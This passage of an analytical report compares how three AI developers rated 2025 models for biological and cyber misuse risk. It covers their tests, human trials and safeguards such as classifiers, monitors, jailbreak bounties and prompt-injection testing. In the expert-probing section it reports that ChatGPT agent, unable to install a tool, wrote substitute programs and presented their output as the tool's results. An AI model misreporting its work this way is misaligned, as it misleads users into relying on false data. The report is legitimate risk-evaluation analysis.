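OpenAI thus required much stronger evidence for a High rating in cyber than in biology. ChatGPT agent had also fallen short on some biological tests, including one on correcting faulty laboratory procedures, where it scored below the median PhD scientist. OpenAI did not treat that result as disqualifying. In cyber, a model stayed below High if it failed to excel at even one of the required skills.

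OpenAI's greater caution about biology than cyber is defensible. A model that cannot complete a simulated attack has failed at something close to the real task, while one that answers a laboratory question badly might still help with other steps. Misjudging biological risk could also lead to far more deaths. But OpenAI's caution doesn't mean its models were closer to causing biological harm than cyber harm.

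### Google DeepMind: the exception

Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, Google DeepMind formally warned about cyber before biology. It reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first of its models to reach the cyber alert threshold, but concluded that the model had not reached the Critical Capability Level (CCL) itself. The company introduced safeguards and began testing more often.

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which works on several possible answers to a problem in parallel, triggered the first CBRN alert. Google DeepMind gave it a full assessment because its abilities were exceptionally different from those of earlier Gemini 2.5 models. Eight internal and seven external experts examined whether the model could help a poorly resourced attacker through each stage of selected scenarios. They then estimated how much it would raise the attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save.

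The experts disagreed about how likely such an attack was to succeed without AI, but judged that the model helped substantially more than web searches with some stages. Their judgement and the model's general abilities were the main reasons for the alert. Independent testers' interim results were more mixed. Some of the model's answers were specific enough to act on, but others contained errors that only an expert would notice, which is a serious obstacle for an attacker without expertise.

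Google DeepMind released Deep Think before deciding whether it had reached the CBRN level. The company called for further study and meanwhile prepared a safety case as if the model had reached that level. Its Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the safety case before launch. In cyber, Deep Think reached the alert threshold again, but the company found that the model had reached neither of the two cyber levels then in force.

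By November, Google DeepMind had changed both of its biological judgements. It reported that further analysis had "confirmed" that Deep Think had not reached the CBRN level. It also found that its new model, Gemini 3 Pro, did not reach even the CBRN alert threshold. Gemini 3 Pro did reach the cyber alert threshold, but not the cyber level.

### How much of Google's reversal came from the model

Google DeepMind had replaced its framework in September, between the two assessments. The new CBRN definition was based on additional expected harm instead of an attacker's ability to cause mass casualties. The company described the new method as better calibrated to real-world harm and less focused on a model's capability in isolation.

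A loss of biological knowledge does not appear to explain why the alert disappeared with Gemini 3 Pro. The model scored significantly higher than Deep Think on a set of questions about laboratory research, with a notable gain on planning how to copy and join DNA, and its score on a virology test did not change significantly.

In August, experts reported that Deep Think gave substantial help with some stages of an attack. In November, they found that Gemini 3 Pro gave minimal help, mostly by saving time, because its biological answers lacked the detail and the correct sequences of steps that an attacker would need. Part of this gap could be a real difference between the models. Deep Think uses extra computation on each problem, so it may have given fuller answers to difficult questions, even though its multiple-choice scores were no better.

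The new definition also changed how much such findings counted. In August Google DeepMind asked experts how much time the model would save an attacker and used their answers in its assessment. In November it acknowledged that Gemini 3 Pro saved time, but decided this was not enough to add expected harm at severe scale. The same time saving might therefore have led the company to raise an alert in August but not in November.

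Before reaching its conclusion on Gemini 3 Pro, the company also considered new preliminary results from an outside laboratory trial in which novices worked with AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those results could have changed its view of how much a model's good answers help someone doing laboratory work, even if the models and the definition had stayed the same.

Judging Gemini 3 Pro under the February definition, or Deep Think under the September one, would distinguish between these explanations. Google DeepMind published no assessment of Gemini 3 Pro under the February definition. It may have judged Deep Think under the September definition, but it did not say which definition it used when it cleared Deep Think, and it gave no details of that analysis.

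Cyber offers a partial check, because Google DeepMind revised the cyber definition at the same time and the alert remained. The check is only partial because the company assessed the two areas differently. In cyber, it compared the number of difficult hacking challenges a model solved with a set threshold. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12, up from six for the Gemini 2.5 models, and a rise that large could trigger an alert even under a stricter definition. In CBRN, the company relied on experts' overall judgement, so a change in the question they were answering could more easily change the result.

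The CBRN alert probably disappeared mainly because Google DeepMind had revised its framework. Scientific test scores had held steady or risen, and the company mentioned the new calibration when it reported the result. The reason for the later conclusion on Deep Think is less clear, but it may simply be that the company studied the model more carefully after releasing it with the question unresolved.

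The November report alone is weak evidence that cyber capabilities had overtaken biological ones at Google DeepMind, because the company had changed how it measured both. The order of the first alerts is better evidence. Under the February definitions, Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered the cyber alert, and no model triggered a CBRN alert until Deep Think. However, this order shows only which alert threshold a model reached first, and the company set both thresholds.

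### The safeguards each ruling triggered

Safeguards are a useful measure of how seriously each company took its own conclusions, because they take more money and staff than publishing a rating does and sometimes block legitimate customers. In 2025 the strongest safeguards against misuse were for biology.

Anthropic's main ASL-3 defence, a set of classifiers that block dangerous answers, at first covered only biological weapons. The company was considering extending it to some other CBRN threats. It paid outside researchers to find universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that reliably defeat a model's safeguards, and hired firms to watch public forums and black markets for them. Vetted organisations with legitimate needs could apply for exemptions. The ASL-3 safeguards blocked every harmful answer when Anthropic repeated the biology questions from its standard test of harmful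 requests.

The policy required no comparable safeguards against hacking. Anthropic did act on cyber misuse, and in November it promised to publish its findings on threats and step up its efforts to counter them, but it chose these measures case by case. The security measures in ASL-3 help indirectly, since a thief could use a stolen model for cyberattacks as well as for biological misuse.

The High rating led OpenAI to introduce a large programme of biological safeguards. The company ran two automated monitors on all of ChatGPT agent's traffic. A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model then decided whether each answer was safe to show. Specialists helped review suspicious accounts, and OpenAI could ban users or, in extreme cases, notify the police.

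OpenAI published figures for how well these layers worked. On prompts written by biologists trying to defeat the model, its training alone produced a safe answer about 88% of the time. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the reasoning monitor caught about 84% of the answers it should have caught, and roughly a third of the answers it flagged were harmless. OpenAI had chosen to accept more false alarms so that it would miss fewer dangerous answers. It also protected against the model helping experts work with known biological threats, which is outside its definition of High, because the specialists it consulted were worried about that too.

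OpenAI's July safeguards for High capability covered only biological and chemical risks. The company also commissioned human testers to test the product's defenses against biological misuse and prompt injection, in which a malicious website plants instructions for the agent to follow. Prompt injection is a cybersecurity threat to ChatGPT's users, but the cyber rating concerns people who use the model to attack others.

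Google DeepMind came closest to treating the two fields alike. For Deep Think, it described its CBRN safeguards at length, including limits on requests per user, automated monitoring, expert review of suspicious conversations and the closure of abusive accounts. For cyber, it reported only that it had introduced safeguards and was testing more often. With Gemini 3 Pro, however, it adopted precautionary safeguards in both fields, even though the model had not triggered an alert for CBRN. The cyber safeguards were meant to block concrete help with attacks while allowing users to analyse publicly known flaws or discuss how to write secure code. Google DeepMind judged that they substantially reduced the risk.

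The companies' heavier investment in biological safeguards is good evidence that they took the danger seriously, but weaker evidence that they expected biological harm to come sooner than cyber harm. They had reason to prepare for a disaster even if it was unlikely, and biological safeguards affect relatively few customers. Anthropic expected its classifiers to interfere with only a narrow range of traffic. Similar controls on hacking could affect many more people, since defenders often need the same help as attackers.

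### What "cannot rule out" proves

The phrase "cannot rule out" comes from rule-out tests, in which a low score shows that a model is safely below the threshold. Anthropic stated that when a model passes the mark on such a test, the test can no longer rule out the danger, but the model has not necessarily reached the threshold. To show that it has, the company needs a harder test, and even then its leaders weigh all the evidence before deciding.

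A company may say it "cannot rule out" that a model has reached a threshold whether it thinks this is unlikely or very likely. Suppose it rules out a threshold only when it is at least 95% confident that the model is below it. It would then be unable to rule out the threshold if it thought there was a 6% chance, or a 90% chance, that the model had reached it. None of the three companies published such a probability for its precautionary rulings. Google DeepMind explained that it adds a safety margin for uncertainty about its tests and threat models, so a model could receive the "cannot rule out" label while still some way below the threshold.

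The phrase means that the company's evidence no longer gave it enough confidence to declare the model safe without extra protections. Anthropic did not reach this conclusion automatically, since it was able to clear Claude Sonnet 4 in the same round of tests in which it could not clear Opus 4. The precaution therefore reflected a real difference in the two models' performance, though it didn't show that Opus 4 could help a novice build a weapon.

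When a company was unsure whether a model had reached a capability threshold, it did not always later confirm that it had. Google DeepMind eventually concluded that Deep Think had not reached the company's CBRN level. Anthropic never announced such a conclusion for Opus 4. By November it was attributing the ASL-3 protections on Opus 4.5 to the model's "demonstrated capabilities", firmer language than it had used in May, but it still did not declare that the model had crossed CBRN-3. OpenAI continued to rate successive models High in biology.

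The phrase is least reliable for comparing biology with cyber, because companies can test hacking much more directly, by seeing whether a model completes an attack in a simulated network. After Gemini 3 Pro solved nearly all the difficult challenges in Google DeepMind's older set, the company gave it 13 new ones that simulated entire attacks. The model completed none, and the company concluded that it was below the cyber level. No company can ask volunteers to build a biological weapon, so in biology they depend on written plans, expert opinion and harmless laboratory work. If a model were equally close to danger in both fields, its developer would probably become unable to rule out danger in biology sooner than in cyber.

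Comparing one company's rulings on one threshold over time avoids this problem. In May Anthropic could "confidently rule out" that Opus 4 needed ASL-4 protections, but in November it had real doubts about whether Opus 4.5 was below the CBRN-4 threshold. Some of those doubts came from Anthropic's poor understanding of state weapons programmes, which was not new. But Opus 4.5 was also more useful to experts than earlier models, and an outside specialist judged some of its ideas for enhanced biological threats credible, which had not happened before. Biological capability was still rising in the months when the companies shifted their warnings towards cyber.

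## The tests and human trials behind the biological judgements

Most of the evidence that models were improving in biology came from written work. The companies gave their models questions to answer, had experts probe the models, and compared the plans that people wrote with and without AI. The models often did as well as scientists with PhDs. But in the one large trial that put novices in a laboratory, those with AI completed the core tasks no more often than those with only the internet.

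### Question sets

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test consists of problems that arise in laboratory work with viruses, often with images. Many of the questions depend on tacit knowledge, which people usually learn by doing a job rather than reading about it. In the hardest version, an answer is correct only if it selects every true statement and no false one. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

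Anthropic used that expert average as its warning threshold. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had released under the weaker ASL-2 protections, had already passed it, so passing it did not distinguish Claude Opus 4 from the earlier model. In November, Anthropic reported a score of 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.5, more than twice the experts' average.

OpenAI tested its models on 350 of SecureBio's virology troubleshooting questions, on which humans averaged 40%. ChatGPT agent scored no higher than earlier OpenAI models, but all of them beat the human average, including GPT-4o from 2024. Google DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on an earlier version of the test, in which each question has a single correct answer. Because the formats differ, the scores can't be used to rank the two companies' models at virology.

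OpenAI also tested whether its models could correct faulty laboratory procedures. Each of the 108 questions gives a published procedure containing a serious error, describes the result of following it, and asks how to fix the procedure. OpenAI removed the original multiple-choice options to make the test harder and more realistic. Nineteen scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience took the same test. Their median score was 42%, and their consensus score was 54%. ChatGPT agent scored higher than OpenAI's earlier models but below both human scores. OpenAI had previously reported 43% for o3, just above the median scientist, but lowered that result after further work to exclude answers the model could have looked up.

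OpenAI's test of tacit knowledge gave a more worrying result. Its multiple-choice questions cover details that people normally learn only from colleagues or by trying a procedure themselves. OpenAI wrote the questions with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific and did not publish them, so models could not have seen them in training. Every model OpenAI tested beat 63%, the score of a PhD expert at the 80th percentile, but none reached the experts' consensus score of 80%.

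The test format probably explains part of the difference between these two results. A model may recognise a right answer in a list without being able to produce it on its own, and people working in a laboratory don't have a list of answers to choose from. The open-ended test is therefore a better guide to how much practical help a novice would get, and on that test the models still scored below the median scientist.

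Anthropic's results also improved on some tests but not on others. Claude Opus 4 beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than Sonnet 3.7 and well below the warning threshold of 27. Anthropic considered this test unreliable because people graded the answers by hand. Opus 4 did much better on two long tasks about obtaining viruses that combined genetic design with laboratory procedures. Anthropic had decided that a score below 50% would help rule out the need for ASL-3 and that a score above 80% would be evidence that a model needed it. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other. Most of its improvement over earlier models came from the genetic design, which is done on a computer.

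By November, Opus 4.5 had passed the 80% mark on both tasks, scoring 84.5% and 91.2%, but Anthropic did not declare that the model had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold.

Those scores count the best of five attempts. On a different test, of creative problems in harmless biology, Opus 4 averaged 45%, but scored 81% when Anthropic counted only the best of 30 answers to each question. Anthropic relied on the average because an attacker would have no way to tell which answer was right. The same objection applies, less strongly, to the best-of-five scores.

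Question sets are better at showing that a model lacks dangerous capabilities than at showing that it has them, because a model that can answer questions about virology may still be of little help in practice. Google DeepMind described the information in its multiple-choice questions as necessary but not sufficient for causing severe harm. Ho and Berg (2025) made the same point in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI. They estimated that automatically graded questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

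Ho and Berg considered the Virology Capabilities Test the most informative of the public question sets. They doubted the value of asking models to find errors inserted into a published procedure, because an attacker could look up the correct version. They also found that by mid-2025 models scored close to the maximum on most public sets. The sets could therefore no longer rule out dangerous biological capabilities in the best models, which had been their best use.

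### Experts probing the models

Eight members of SecureBio's AI group tested ChatGPT agent for OpenAI, using a version without its usual safeguards. They gave it ten very hard biology questions that required a thorough search of the scientific literature. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 had averaged 1.5 correct answers over ten runs.

That gap may overstate the agent's advantage, because SecureBio had deliberately chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong. A model with different weaknesses would tend to do better on them even if it were no more capable overall. On 15 virology questions that o3 usually failed, the agent failed too. It did worse than o3 on two further sets, but the product had apparently changed during testing and was answering after only a few seconds of reasoning. SecureBio concluded that the agent was roughly as capable as o3 except on tasks that benefit from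 finding and combining many sources. It considered the agent's advantage on those tasks useful to a malicious person.

SecureBio also saw the agent fail to install a tool for designing proteins, then write substitute programs and present their output as the tool's results. An experienced biologist might notice, but a beginner would probably carry on with false data.

Seven other experts each spent three to five hours with the model and, on average, rated its success on the tasks they tried at 7.7 out of 10. It answered questions about as well as a specialist but was less reliable when it had to use software or carry out a series of actions. According to OpenAI, the experts expected it to help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields most, because these people already had laboratory experience and judgement. They thought an inexperienced person would still need practical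 skills. Some of the model's mistakes could waste months of work and thousands of dollars, even for a semi-experienced person.

OpenAI's High threshold concerns novices, but these experts expected more skilled people to benefit most. They also saw a danger from novices with resources and persistence, though they were predicting how such people would behave rather than observing them.

Google DeepMind's testers reached similar conclusions. The eight internal and seven external experts who examined Deep Think judged that it gave substantial help with some stages of an attack. But Google DeepMind chose their scenarios partly because earlier tests had raised concerns in those areas, so the finding covers areas where the model was likely to be strongest. For Gemini 3 Pro, the company gave its experts a short answer for each stage of a scenario, based only on internet sources, which they could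 compare with the model's. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro might save time for technically trained people. For people with less training, Google DeepMind reported "minimal and sometimes negative utility". Utility can be negative if a beginner follows wrong advice that a web search would not have given.

Staff from the consultancy Deloitte spent three days questioning Claude Opus 4 for Anthropic. They found that the model substantially increased the risk in parts of the process of acquiring a biological weapon, but also made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

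Expert probing can find strengths and weaknesses that a fixed set of questions would miss. Its main drawback is that the expert has to imagine being a novice. A virologist knows what to ask after a vague answer and can discard a wrong one, which makes a model look more useful to beginners than it is. But a few hours of testing may not reveal what a determined person could learn over several months.

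### Planning trials

In a planning trial, researchers observe what people produce with a model's help. For its Claude Opus 4 trial, Anthropic recruited groups of eight to ten people through outside firms and gave each person up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had a Claude model without safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans against a list of the key steps.

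The control group scored 25% on average. People with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and people with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic divided each assisted score by the control score to calculate uplift, which gave 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. Sonnet 3.7's uplift in the previous round was 1.53, after Deloitte applied its updated grading.

An uplift of 2.53 means that plans written with Claude earned about two and a half times as many marks as plans written without it, which doesn't make an attack two and a half times as likely to succeed. If a plan has ten steps and a serious mistake in any of them makes it fail, someone who gets six steps right instead of three doubles their score, but the plan still fails. In Anthropic's trial, every participant made at least one critical error, with or without Claude.

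Anthropic judged that an uplift of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that an uplift of 5 or more would create significant additional risk. The control score was 25%, so an uplift of 2.8 corresponds to a score of 70%, seven points above Opus 4's result, and an uplift of 5 corresponds to a score of 125%. Ho and Berg pointed this out and noted that Anthropic had not said whether scores could exceed 100%. If they could not, the highest possible uplift was 4, and no model could have reached 5 in this trial.

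Anthropic also gave an alternative upper mark, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If this means a gain of 80 percentage points, it was unattainable too, because the control group scored 25% and could gain at most 75 points, and the scale had no danger level that a model could reach. If it means a score of 80%, a model could have reached it with an uplift of 3.2, and Opus 4, at 63%, was 17 points short.

The groups were also too small to reliably distinguish an uplift of 2.53 from the limit of 2.8. Anthropic reported both the control score and the Opus 4 score with a margin of 13 points either way. If that margin describes the spread among individuals in groups of nine, each average is uncertain by about four points. Shifting the two averages by that amount in opposite directions gives an uplift between about 2.0 and 3.3, so Anthropic was sensible not to treat a result just under the limit as a pass.

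Anthropic ran a harder trial in which PhD-level experts had to write a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. It used the trial to judge whether its models were approaching CBRN-4, the threshold for helping state programmes. Dividing each assisted score by the reported uplift gives the approximate score of the matching internet-only group.

| Model | Score with the model | Internet-only score (calculated) | Uplift | Average critical failures with the model |
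|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 40.3% | 31% | 1.32 | 9.57 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 49.8% | 27% | 1.82 | 8.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.8% | 34% | 1.97 | 5.8 |

The 17-point rise from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 overstates the model's improvement. Anthropic gave the Opus 4.5 groups four days and the Opus 4 groups two, and the internet-only score rose as well. Uplift, which adjusts for the higher internet-only score, rose much less. With a score about one percentage point higher, Opus 4.5 would have reached the twofold uplift that Anthropic had set in advance as an important signal. Anthropic's other threshold was an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of 18. Even one such failure would probably make a protocol unusable, so the experts' plans were still some way from working.

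These trials did show a change from earlier models. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that a similarly designed experiment in 2023 found no statistically significant difference between attack plans written with AI and those written with only the internet. But a written plan doesn't show whether the person who wrote it could carry it out.

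### The laboratory trial

In 2024, Anthropic ran a small laboratory study in which eight people carried out basic procedures. Anthropic found no sign that Claude helped, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. It took this as a hint that tacit knowledge might be less of an obstacle than many people thought, and it co-sponsored a much larger study through the Frontier Model Forum.

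Panoplia Laboratories, a non-profit now called Active Site, ran that study in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the results the following February. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group had the internet with AI tools blocked, while the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their usual safety classifiers.

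Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks. They had to use a micropipette accurately, keep human cells growing, join pieces of DNA, produce a virus that laboratories commonly use as a research tool, and measure RNA. The researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory and safety training but no instructions, and participants had to work out which materials they needed. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

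The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, joining DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

AI did appear to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of people without it, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates was not quite statistically significant among all participants, but it was significant among those who attended at least 35 sessions. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The plausible range was from 0.74, which would mean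 that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. It would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance if AI had tripled them.

The completion rate was lower than forecast. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) to forecast the result. Hong and colleagues give the forecast as 12% without AI and 27% with it. The trial's margin of error is too wide to rule out the 2.25-fold increase those figures imply. But the trial does contradict the forecast for people with AI, because a 27% success rate would have meant about 21 people and only four succeeded.

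### Why good test scores did not carry over

The gap between test scores and practical help was clearest in joining DNA. Anthropic had reported that Claude Opus 4 matched or beat people on multiple-choice questions about this kind of work, and participants in the trial's AI group had access to Opus 4. Yet the models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI first requested materials sooner, but they were no more likely to request the right ones. Of the 22 steps, completing this task was the only one at which the internet-only group did better.

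The way people used the models may also have limited the benefit. Participants with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded an image, which could have helped them find out what was going wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe in words. But people who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, so heavier use alone would probably not have changed the result.

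SecureBio and the research organisation RAND later analysed the participants' conversations with the models. Their analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so the participants' lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, including on which pieces of DNA to use and how to join them.

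The trial's result will stay valid for longer if novices failed because they lacked practical skill than if they failed because the chatbot was wrong. Each more accurate model could give them better advice, but that would help only a little with a lack of skill. Nobody can tell from the conversations alone how many more people would have succeeded with correct advice, because they would still have had to carry it out.

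Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect when novices worked only on a computer. With AI, they were about four times as accurate as people with only the internet, and they beat experts on some tests. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, compares this with the modest effect in the laboratory. Together, the two trials suggest that AI had already removed much of a novice's disadvantage in answering questions about biology, but not in laboratory work.

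Skilled people may benefit more than novices. OpenAI worked with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, on a test in which GPT-5 improved a harmless procedure for copying DNA. After several rounds of laboratory experiments, the procedure was 79 times as efficient. The test did not examine whether GPT-5 could teach a beginner to carry out a procedure. The result fits the view of OpenAI's seven experts that trained people had the most to gain, and a trial with novices cannot measure how much trained people gain.

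### What the trial means for the 2025 rulings

The trial ended on 22 August, too late to inform the precautionary decisions that Anthropic and OpenAI had made in May and July. It is most relevant to Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4, because participants could use that model from the first day. It is much less relevant to the OpenAI models rated High, because Hong and colleagues did not list ChatGPT agent among the models, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks.

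The result makes it less likely that Opus 4 could significantly help a novice produce a biological weapon, but the trial's statistical power was too low to rule this out. In an account published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's leaders wrote that the result had led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat.

Google DeepMind used the preliminary results when it assessed Gemini 3 Pro. It acknowledged that they concerned an earlier model but considered them a useful sign of how much a model's information helps people with physical work. That was reasonable as a general lesson, but the results were weaker evidence about Gemini 3 Pro, because it had improved notably on questions about joining DNA, the task on which the trial's models had given so much bad advice.

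The conditions of the trial could make the danger look larger or smaller than it was. Unlike a real attacker, participants did not have to find a laboratory, buy materials without attracting attention or combine the separate tasks into one project. But an attacker might have more than eight weeks, stronger motivation and more practice at getting good answers from AI.

The trial also weakens one argument for treating biology as the more immediate danger, which is that Anthropic and OpenAI applied safeguards to biology first. The best direct evidence from that period suggests the models gave novices only modest help with laboratory work, which hacking does not require.

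### Whether the tests measured weapons risk

Ho and Berg published their criticism in June 2025, before the laboratory trial began. They reviewed eight AI companies' biological tests and concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. One reason they gave was that the tests left out the main physical obstacles. Making a virus takes hands-on skill and a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed.

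Another reason was secrecy. Anthropic did not publish the grading scheme for its planning trial or explain how it chose its limits of 2.8 and 5. Ho and Berg accepted that some details could help an attacker, but they doubted that this explained every omission. The range of possible scores, for example, would not help anyone make a weapon. They also noted that companies have an incentive to test too little or understate what they find, since a worrying result can lead to costly restrictions. Because each company ran its own private tests, nobody could say how OpenAI's o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's planning trial.

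Anthropic conceded much of this, calling its written trials imperfect proxies for real situations and saying it was unsure how uplift on a test translates into uplift in the world. But it argued that it did not need proof to act. It placed biological attacks with AI among "low-probability/high-impact scenarios" and said it had acted because it could no longer confidently rule out that its best model would help. It also argued that physical obstacles were shrinking, as synthetic DNA became cheaper and standard kits and equipment became easier to buy. OpenAI had also called its rating of ChatGPT agent precautionary.

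Ho and Berg largely agreed with Anthropic's decision. They thought the tests covered enough of the process to make the danger plausible, and that the missing evidence left the risk uncertain but did not show that it was low.

The laboratory trial addressed only part of their criticism. It tested hands-on skill but not access to a laboratory, since the researchers supplied one. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow human cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard without a teacher, but very few people in either group completed all three core tasks. Writing for SecureBio, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that inexperience is a weak protection, because the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The cell-growing result supports their argument, but the low completion rate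 suggests that most beginners can still fail when they need to use several basic skills in sequence.

There is also a practical argument for acting before such evidence exists. According to METR, the trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and developers released four new leading models while it ran. A company usually releases a model only days or weeks after finishing it, and safeguards such as Anthropic's classifiers probably take months to build. A company that waited for a laboratory trial to show that a model was dangerous would already have released it, and might have no working safeguards to add.

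## The tests behind the cyber judgements

A company can test a model's hacking ability by giving it a computer, some tools and a target, and seeing whether it breaks in. Models improved sharply on tests like these in 2025. OpenAI's score on hacking exercises rose from 27% to 76% between August and November, and Google DeepMind's newest model solved nearly all of the company's established hard challenges. But the same models failed at the most realistic attacks the companies set them. Part of OpenAI's rise came from a model that could keep working for longer, and that model didn't necessarily know more about hacking.

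### What each kind of test measures

Capture-the-flag challenges are simple to grade, because the model either retrieves the hidden string or doesn't. OpenAI uses public challenges that involve attacking websites and live programs, reverse-engineering software to find flaws, and breaking encryption. An in-house cybersecurity expert sorts them into high school, collegiate and professional levels. At the two higher levels, a solution must combine at least two steps and can't come straight from a textbook. The model works on a Linux computer with common hacking tools installed and can run commands much as a person would.

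Each challenge has a planned route to the flag, so there is always a weakness to find. OpenAI acknowledges that these exercises test isolated technical skills. A real attacker may also have to deceive employees, avoid suspicion and change plans when defenders respond. Because the challenges are public, a model's training data may include some of the solutions.

CVE-Bench is a public set of real flaws in web applications, named after Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the standard catalogue of known software flaws. OpenAI ran 34 of its 40 challenges, omitting the rest because of technical problems. It told the model what to achieve but not what the flaw was, and it withheld the application's source code, so the model had to probe the application from outside. OpenAI counted only single attempts because it wanted to know how consistently a model could exploit flaws that its experts considered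 fairly simple. CVE-Bench's main gap is that it covers only web applications, while flaws in operating systems can matter much more to an attacker.

A cyber range is a simulated network of several computers. The model is given a goal and must plan an attack, find weaknesses and combine them to reach it. This is the most realistic of OpenAI's three tests, but nobody defends the network or watches for intruders. The network also lacks the clutter that builds up over years of use, which makes the best route of attack easier to spot.

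### OpenAI's rise from 27% to 76%

In December, OpenAI published capture-the-flag scores of 27% for GPT-5 and 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model specialised for programming. OpenAI ran each challenge 16 times and used the results to estimate how often a model would succeed at least once in 12 attempts. The scores are therefore not the share of individual attempts that succeeded.

If every challenge were equally hard and a model had a chance *p* of solving one in a single attempt, the share it solved at least once in 12 attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)¹². A score of 27% then corresponds to a *p* of about 2.6%, and 76% to about 11%. On this assumption, the success rate in single attempts rose roughly fourfold, more steeply than the published scores, though the November model would still fail about eight out of nine attempts.

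Real challenges vary in difficulty. At the other extreme, a model might solve some challenges every time and the rest never, in which case its success rate in single attempts would equal its published score. The true rate lies between these extremes, which means between 2.6% and 27% for GPT-5 and between 11% and 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The published scores therefore show that the newer model could solve many more challenges, but not how reliably it solved them.

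Counting the best of several attempts makes more sense in cyber than in biology. Anthropic discounted its best-of-30 biology scores because an attacker could not tell which of the 30 answers was right. A hacker knows immediately whether an attempt has worked and can try again if it hasn't, though failed attempts can alert the defenders. Fouad Matin of OpenAI told Axios that attacks that depend on a model trying things for a long time would be "caught pretty easily" in any defended environment. That reassurance doesn't extend to the many organisations with weak defences.

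OpenAI attributed much of the improvement to longer working memory. A model's context window limits how much text it can handle at once. Hacking fills this window quickly because the model has to explore many routes and each command can produce pages of output. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was the first OpenAI model trained to continue across several windows, through a process called compaction, and OpenAI let it use up to ten in the cyber tests. Earlier models tended to lose track of the task or run out of space in the window.

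This was a real gain in capability, since someone misusing the model could benefit from it too. It also helps explain why cyber scores could rise so quickly. When a model can work for longer, its results improve on many hacking tasks at once, but this is much less help to a person doing laboratory work by hand.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports that the main GPT-5 reasoning model could not solve any of the five cyber-range scenarios without hints. A smaller, cheaper version solved one of them in two of 30 attempts. OpenAI thought this was probably because the main model usually stopped sooner.

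By November the range results had improved as well. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed four scenarios, all of which GPT-5 had failed. It also passed two of four new scenarios and partly solved a third. It failed the most sophisticated one, which required controlling a machine through an unstable connection and then gaining greater access to a second machine.

A model passed a scenario on the range if it succeeded in at least one of 16 attempts, so chance can easily change a result. A model that succeeds in 5% of its attempts at a scenario has about a 56% chance of passing it. In OpenAI's first test, ChatGPT agent failed all 16 attempts at one scenario, but it later solved that scenario once in 30 attempts.

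The December results also show that a difference of one or two scenarios means little. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) called GPT-5.2-Codex the most cyber-capable model the company had deployed, yet the model passed eight of 11 scenarios, while GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had passed nine. One of the eight was a scenario no earlier model had solved, and GPT-5.2-Codex solved it in a way the designers had not intended.

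On CVE-Bench, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max succeeded in about 80% of single attempts on flaws that OpenAI's experts thought relatively straightforward. The company considered this strong but not consistent enough for a High rating.

### An outside tester found no improvement

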